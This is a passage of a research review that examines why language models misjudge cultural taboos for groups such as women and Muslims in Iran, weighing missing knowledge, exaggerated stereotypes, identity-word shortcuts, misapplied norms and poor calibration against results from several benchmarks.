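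In *RoleConflictBench*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) generated 13,914 stories about people torn between two roles, such as a researcher with a paper due and a sick child at home. They drew on 65 roles, varied how urgent each duty was, and asked ten models which role the narrator should put first. The models often kept choosing the same role even when the other was more urgent. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred occupations to other kinds of role, and high-income roles to low-income ones (57.9% to 42.1%). Qwen3 slightly preferred the low-income roles.

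Shin and colleagues say that all ten models did worse than chance at following urgency, but their score overstates the problem. It penalizes firm preferences so heavily that a model could side with the more urgent role in two thirds of the unequal cases and still score below chance.

GPT-4.1 also ranked religious roles unevenly. Jewish, Christian and Muslim roles each received 28% to 30% of its preference within this category, while Hindu roles received 9.7% and Buddhist roles 3.4%. But the test has only ten religious roles, about two for each religion, and each role has its own duties, so the differences may reflect the duties rather than the religions. The test also shows only which duty GPT-4.1 prioritises, not whether it would label either choice taboo.

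*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used persona prompting, in which models answered questions about values as members of different professions, so it can't show whether a model judges teachers' behaviour too strictly.

### Asking GPT-5 about university students

The 90-society benchmark includes the only direct test of student status. Most of its human raters were students, so Eriksson and colleagues wondered whether GPT-5 looked inaccurate only because they had asked it about "people". They repeated the task for 54 societies with enough student respondents, replacing "people" with "university students". The table gives correlations across societies, as in the main benchmark.

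| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Students in the survey and the full survey sample | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 on students and GPT-5 on people in general | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 on students and students in the survey | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 on people in general and students in the survey | 0.28 |

The new wording clearly changed GPT-5's answers but hardly made them more accurate. Real students ranked the societies almost exactly as the full sample did, while GPT-5 changed the order. Part of that change may be noise, because GPT-5's estimates vary even when the wording stays the same.

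The 0.98 correlation doesn't show that students agree with older people, because the full sample includes so many students that the comparison is largely between students and themselves. GPT-5 might also have made students more lenient everywhere, which would not affect any of these correlations.

More importantly for taboos, the students in this test are the judges, whereas the errors in the Iranian study concerned how students' own behaviour is judged. GPT-5 could badly mispredict what students think and still accurately predict what teachers forbid them to do.

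### The test that is missing

No published study seems to have changed only the actor's religion, or only the actor's occupation, and compared the model's answers with human taboo labels. Khan and colleagues changed only religion, but they examined the wording of emails. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes moral dilemmas with small edits that add the relationship between the people involved. Researchers could adapt this method to occupations.

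Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the word "Muslim" makes a model more likely to call something taboo, or whether Muslims simply appear in harder examples. The same uncertainty applies to the word "teacher". The existing evidence doesn't rule out these biases either. A model might score 94% on Islamic knowledge but still judge every Muslim by the strictest rule it has learned, or describe Catholicism favourably but miss Catholic taboos.

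To test religion, researchers could reasonably start with the Ramadan lunch, describing the same meal at home for a practising Muslim, a Muslim who doesn't practise, a Muslim who is ill, a Christian, and someone of no stated religion. People from the community would label each version. If they accepted the Christian's lunch but the model labelled it taboo, the model would be applying the rule too widely. If they labelled the lunch taboo only for the healthy, practising Muslim but the model also labelled it taboo for the one who doesn't practise, the model would be treating Muslims as more alike than their own community does.

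The effect of occupation is harder to isolate because a job usually brings its own rules. The comparison is cleaner for behaviour outside work, for example when a teacher and an accountant both dance at a cousin's wedding. Even then, some communities expect teachers to set an example in their free time, so a model that judges the teacher more strictly might be right.

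## Are the errors due to stereotypes, missing knowledge or poor calibration?

A model that wrongly calls a woman's behaviour taboo may not know the local rule. It may know that the rules are stricter for women but exaggerate the difference. The word "woman" may make it more likely to answer "taboo" whatever the behaviour, or the model may apply a rule that belongs to another country or community. Each of these four causes would produce a different pattern of errors.

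Missing knowledge makes a model worse at telling taboos from acceptable behaviour, so both false alarms and misses rise. In the run that Saffari and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 9% of acceptable behaviour and missed 28% of taboos. If its sensitivity *d′* for one group were 1.2 instead of 1.91, with the same criterion *c*, it would wrongly flag 16% of acceptable behaviour and miss 41% of taboos.

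If a model uses an identity word as a shortcut to the answer "taboo", its criterion (*c*) falls instead. Lowering *c* by 0.3 for one group would raise the false-alarm rate for that group from 9% to 15% but cut the miss rate from 28% to 19%.

Exaggerating the difference between two groups causes false alarms for the group with the stricter rules and misses for the other. Applying a rule too widely causes false alarms for people it doesn't bind, such as a Christian who eats lunch during Ramadan.

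Poor calibration means that a model's stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. It can accompany any of the four, so it isn't really an alternative to them.

Women appear on the Iranian study's lists for both false alarms and misses. Of the three explanations, only missing knowledge predicts both errors for one group without further assumptions, though the lists may be based on very few cases.

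### Missing knowledge of local rules

When the prompt named Iran, GPT-4o's F1 for taboos was almost as high on Iran-specific norms (0.79) as on general norms (0.81). If the model had little knowledge of Iran, its score on the Iran-specific norms should be much lower.

GPT-4o's average over all three labels fell further, from 0.61 on the general norms to 0.55 on the Iran-specific norms, but largely because the Iran-specific set has more norms labeled "Normal", the label it scores lowest on. "Normal" makes up about 36% of the Iran-specific norms and 27% of the general norms. If the Iran-specific norms had the same mix of labels as the general norms, GPT-4o's average on them would be about 0.60.

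This is only weak evidence against missing knowledge, because "specific" here means that the label would change outside Iran, not that the norm is obscure. The hijab rule, for example, is specific to a few countries but widely known. A better test would compare norms that people often write about with norms they rarely mention.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain errors that disappear when the prompt names Iran, since the model must already have known enough to correct them. The models tested on CulShield also often helped users break taboos that the models had recognised when asked directly.

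Newer models still have large gaps in cultural knowledge. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 cultural questions, 186 of which concern social norms and customs. Native speakers wrote the questions in 11 languages, not including Farsi, and each question has one short factual answer.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong | Score on norms and customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
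| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 48.5 |

The score in the last column combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that were correct. Letting the models look up information helped only slightly and unevenly.

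These results overstate how often models get ordinary questions about customs wrong, because the researchers reviewed the questions that models answered easily and replaced some of them. A model can also know a fact about a custom without knowing whether people condemn those who ignore it. But a model that gets a third to a half of such questions wrong is probably unaware of some taboos too.

Missing knowledge could cause more errors about one group than another if people write less about the first group's customs. To test this, a researcher could ask the model to state each rule, then check whether its errors about women mostly involve rules it stated incorrectly.

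### Exaggerating real differences

In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) model how people exaggerate the traits of a group. In the model, a trait comes to mind more easily when it is more common in the group than in a comparison group, and people then overestimate how common it is. Their example is red hair, which people associate with the Irish although only about 10% of Irish people have it.

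Let P(*t* | *G*) be the true share of group *G* with trait *t*, and let *R*(*t*) be that share divided by the share in the comparison group. One version of the model gives the distorted belief as

P\*(*t* | *G*) = P(*t* | *G*) × *R*(*t*)^θ / Σₛ P(*s* | *G*) × *R*(*s*)^θ

The sum runs over all possible traits, so the beliefs add up to 100%. The weight θ sets how strongly beliefs are distorted, and when θ is 0, they are accurate.

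For taboos, the two "traits" are being taboo and being acceptable. Suppose a class of behaviour is taboo in 60% of cases for women and 20% for men, and θ is 1.

| | Women: taboo | Women: acceptable | Men: taboo | Men: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Ratio to the other gender | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Share × ratio | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 1.60 |
| Distorted belief | 90% | 10% | 4% | 96% |

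These beliefs increase the difference between women and men from the real 40 percentage points to 86. If a model's labels followed them, it would call 90 of 100 behaviours by women taboo when only 60 are, giving at least 30 false alarms. It would call 4 of 100 behaviours by men taboo when 20 are, giving at least 16 misses.

Bordalo and colleagues say such beliefs contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate a real difference. This exaggeration explains false alarms for women and misses for men, but not why women would be on both lists. It could explain that only if the test also included behaviours with stricter rules for men, such as wearing gold jewellery, which Islamic law traditionally forbids only to men. The model would then underestimate how often those behaviours are taboo for women.

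The distortion also depends on which group the model compares these women with. If the comparison were with women in another country, where the same behaviour is taboo in 50% of cases, the model's estimate for these women would be 69% instead of 90%. A researcher could therefore test for exaggeration by changing the comparison group in the prompt.

Language models do exaggerate political differences. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on issues such as health insurance, and compared the answers with the views of the parties' supporters. They used a simpler formula:

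predicted average = (1 + γ) × the group's real average − γ × the other group's real average

The average γ was 0.44 for people who answered the same questions, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. If γ is the same for both parties, the perceived gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one, or about 1.9 times for people, 2.8 for GPT-4, and 4.3 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

Some of this may not be exaggeration, because a party can take more extreme positions than its supporters do, but that can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did. Warning GPT-4 about the tendency cut another measure of exaggeration from 115 to 27, compared with 18 for the supporters' own answers, but the same warning made Llama3-8b slightly worse. Researchers could test whether a similar warning about taboos reduces false alarms for women.

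Exaggerated stereotypes may be unusually easy to find in politics. Bordalo and colleagues report that research on people finds clearer exaggeration in stereotypes about politics and age than in those about gender and race, where many studies found roughly accurate beliefs. Evidence about Republicans is therefore a poor guide to how models judge women.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* covers more subjects, but it asks models to answer surveys as members of a group rather than judge the group's behaviour. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to 67% in the models' answers. The models also made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and larger models exaggerated them at least as much as the smallest one.

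In the same study, country explained too much of the variation in values, whereas Eriksson and colleagues found that models make societies look too alike. Both can be true if a model also makes the people within each society too alike. Suppose the variance of people's answers is 1 between countries and 9 within them, so country explains 10% of the total. If a model shrinks both variances to 0.25, the standard deviation between countries halves, but country now explains 50% of the total.

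The inflated gaps could have the same cause. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's most common answer turns a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. This would happen even if the model didn't overweight whatever makes the groups distinctive.

Models sometimes produce a difference between groups where hardly any exists. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked people what they saw in abstract art and inkblots. Men's and women's answers were so similar that two models predicted the person's gender correctly only 49% and 54% of the time.

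Zhao and colleagues then asked other people to predict what men or women would see. These predictions were easier to tell apart (64% and 75%), and GPT-4o mini's were easier still (71% and 85%). People mostly exaggerated real tendencies, whereas the models' predictions bore little relation to them. If models treat taboos in the same way, they could wrongly flag women's behaviour as taboo even where the rules are the same for both genders. But the study tested only two small models, and inkblots, unlike taboos, involve no rules that a model could learn.

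### Identity words as shortcuts

Older software clearly used identity words as shortcuts for detecting toxicity. For example, the toxic-comment detector that Dixon and colleagues studied had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar associations in language models that wrongly flag harmless online comments as toxic.

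Offensive words only partly explain the errors. All 11 models flagged harmless comments more often when they contained such words, but about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o flagged had none. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are."

The researchers asked three models who had probably written each flagged comment, and in what situation. The models associated the comments with women more than with men. But these associations differed only slightly for comments that the models had correctly accepted, so the associations probably had little to do with the false alarms. Political themes differed more between the two sets of comments.

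To test cause and effect, Wang and colleagues added openings to 5,000 harmless comments, such as one that placed the comment in a discussion about politics. The table shows how many percentage points each opening changed the false-alarm rate by, compared with a neutral opening.

| Opening mentions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Workplace | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
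| Democrats | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Republicans | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 |

A single phrase can therefore cause false alarms, but at most about one per hundred comments. None of the openings mentioned gender or religion, so the effect of "Muslim" could be larger or smaller.

Classifiers can take shortcuts even when the text contains no identity words. In *Suum Cuique*, Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) studied three classifiers of "taboo" language, their term for hateful, offensive and toxic speech. For each of five minority communities, they trained a model on Reddit comments to score how typical a comment was of that community. They reasoned that members seldom say things their community considers taboo, so the classifiers should be less confident when they flag comments typical of that community.

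For the African American community, by contrast, all three classifiers tended to be more confident that a flagged comment was taboo the more typical the comment was. Only 3 of the 15 combinations of classifier and community were fairly free of bias.

The method assumes that common language is acceptable, which isn't always true, since people may often swear in a forum whose members disapprove of it. Still, its results suggest that a classifier can penalise a group for how its members speak. A test that changes only the word "Muslim" in a scenario could likewise miss a shortcut triggered by a name or a turn of phrase.

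Both studies concern language, and calling a comment toxic is different from predicting that a community will condemn what someone did. The gender swaps in English-language conflicts come closer to testing judgments of conduct. In those tests, models were usually slightly more lenient towards women, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they treated an act as more taboo because a woman did it.

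A shortcut fits the Iranian list better for Muslims, because Saffari and colleagues mention them when discussing false alarms but not misses. A test would need to compare predictions for the same behaviours with and without the word "Muslim", including some behaviours unrelated to religion. If adding the word increased false alarms about borrowing a library book, the increase would be hard to explain without a shortcut.

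### Rules applied to the wrong people

ScopeBench, the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, tests whether models know whom a norm applies to. It has 3,323 norms, of which 2,348 belong to particular countries and 975 are universal, such as the ban on torture. Only four norms are from Iran. The country-specific norms come from a survey of people in 49 countries and from existing collections such as SafeWorld. The paper doesn't mention the Iranian dataset as a source.

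When 21 models labelled norms as "universal" or "specific", they rarely labelled a specific norm universal, and the highest rate was 7.6%. Some models made the reverse error much more often, with GPT-4.1 labelling 70% of the universal norms specific. A model that makes this error might miss taboos that hold almost everywhere.

The pattern changed when Liang and colleagues asked about one country at a time. For each country-specific norm, they asked the models about the country it came from, one neighbour and two more distant countries. The models assigned between 3% and 33% of the norms to at least one wrong country, compared with 8% for human annotators.

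Some of these answers may be right, because neighbouring countries often share norms. A Saudi rule about alcohol might also apply in Yemen, but the benchmark counts only the country that supplied the norm as correct.

Much of the difference between models comes from how readily they answer "yes". The *d′* and *c* values in the table are calculated from the published rates, with "yes" to the right country counted as a hit and "yes" to its neighbour as a false alarm.

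| Model | "Yes" to the right country | "Yes" to its neighbour | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 38% | 3% | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 5% | 1.45 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 8% | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 16% | 1.23 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 25% | 1.09 | 0.14 |

Llama 4 Maverick applied norms too widely far more often than o3-mini, but it also identified many more of the right countries. It was somewhat worse at telling neighbouring countries apart and much more likely to answer "yes". A model's tendency to apply norms too widely may therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded.

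In a third test, GPT-5.5 wrote false statements about the norms, and the models judged whether each was accurate. The models accepted the statement or added further errors in 2% to 17% of cases when it presented a local norm as a duty for everyone, and in 41% to 71% when it assigned the norm to a neighbouring country. So if the models' false alarms about Iranians come from misapplied rules, those rules are more likely to be norms from nearby countries than local norms treated as universal.

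Liang and colleagues recorded which demographic group each norm affects but don't report results by group, so their benchmark results don't show whether models apply Muslim rules to Christians, or women's rules to men. The Iranian lists don't suggest that they do. A model that applied Muslim rules to everyone in Iran would raise false alarms about non-Muslims, but non-Muslims are listed among the misses.

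### Why single labels can't measure calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the behaviours it rates as 70% likely to be taboo are taboo, and the same holds for every other probability. Measuring this requires a probability for each behaviour, but Saffari and colleagues asked only for a label, so probabilities of 51% and 99% would have produced the same answer.

Judging a model by its labels alone can also make accurate estimates look like stereotypes. Suppose a model's only information is that a class of behaviour is taboo in 60% of cases for women and 20% for men. It would make the fewest errors by answering "taboo" for every woman and "not taboo" for every man. With 100 behaviours for each group, this would produce 40 false alarms for women and 20 misses for men.

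A model with the distorted beliefs of 90% for women and 4% for men would give the same labels as the first model, so only the probabilities distinguish the two. The first model is perfectly calibrated, while the second model's probabilities are 30 points too high for women and 16 too low for men.

Exaggeration changes a label only when it moves the model's estimate past the cut-off. If the true shares were 40% for women and 20% for men, an accurate model with a cut-off of 50% would answer "not taboo" for everyone and miss 40 taboos per 100 women. With θ = 1, the estimate for women would rise to 64%, and the model would answer "taboo" for every woman. It would then miss no taboos among women but would raise 60 false alarms per 100 women.

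Researchers also need to check calibration separately for each group. In the example with beliefs of 90% and 4%, the average over both genders is 47% and the true share is 40%, so the average looks much more accurate than either group's figure.

A researcher can obtain probabilities by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probability it assigns to the word "taboo", or repeating the question with some randomness and counting the answers. These methods may give different results, so a study should report which one it used. Saffari and colleagues set the randomness to zero, which makes repeating the question uninformative.

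Testing calibration also requires knowing how many annotators chose each label, not only the majority label. If two of three annotators call a behaviour taboo, a model that gives a 67% probability of taboo matches their opinions, but it will look underconfident if the researcher uses only the majority label.

Chen and colleagues found that models stayed highly confident even on unfamiliar cultural questions. These questions were about facts, including facts about customs, rather than taboo judgements. If a model is equally confident in its taboo judgements, users would get little warning of its mistakes.

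*When Synthetic Users Fail* is more relevant to norms because some of its questions are about whether an act is justifiable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a single answer for each simulated person, its answers differed from the human distribution by 0.27 on a scale where 0 means identical. When it gave a probability for each possible answer, the difference fell to 0.04. Single answers can therefore make a model seem much worse at estimating disagreement within a group than it is.

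The probabilities were still slightly worse than a simple table of how people of the same age, sex, education and country usually answer. The study compared them using log-loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the answer a person actually gave. On the values survey, Sonnet scored 1.88 and the table 1.85. Log-loss also depends on how well a model tells people apart, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

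*BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, asks models whether behaviour from NormAd is socially acceptable, first without naming a country and then with the country supplied as evidence. Using this design for Iran would show how much the country's name changes the probability a model gives that a behaviour is acceptable, and whether the change is the right size for women and for men.

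Better calibration wouldn't supply missing knowledge. If a model has no information about a rule, the best probability it can give is the overall share of practices that are taboo. But a user who sees "about 50% likely to be taboo" instead of a confident "acceptable" has a reason to ask somebody local.

### Matching the explanations to the evidence

Missing knowledge best fits the errors for women in the Iranian study, but a prompt that did not name the country would produce much the same pattern. Stereotypes or poor calibration may still account for errors about particular groups or behaviours.

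| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge of local rules | More false alarms and more misses for the same group | Women are on both Iranian lists; Chen and colleagues found large gaps in cultural knowledge | GPT-4o recognised Iran-specific taboos almost as well as general ones; models often ignore taboos they know |
| Exaggeration of real differences | False alarms for the group with stricter rules, misses for the other | Jeoung and colleagues found that models exaggerate party differences more than people do | Women are on both lists; the evidence concerns politics and simulated survey answers; models understate differences between societies |
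| Identity words as shortcuts | More false alarms and fewer misses for the named group | Older toxicity detectors did this; Muslims are on the Iranian list of false alarms only | In the moderation study by Wang and colleagues, a political cue added about one false alarm per hundred comments at most; gender swaps usually favour women slightly |
| Rules applied too widely | False alarms for people whom the rule doesn't bind | Liang and colleagues found that some models assign up to a third of norms to a wrong country | The rate depends on the question format; non-Muslims are on the Iranian list of misses |
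| Poor calibration | Probabilities too high or too low; no fixed pattern in the labels | Chen and colleagues found that models were overconfident on unfamiliar cultural questions | The Iranian study collected only labels, so it can't test this |
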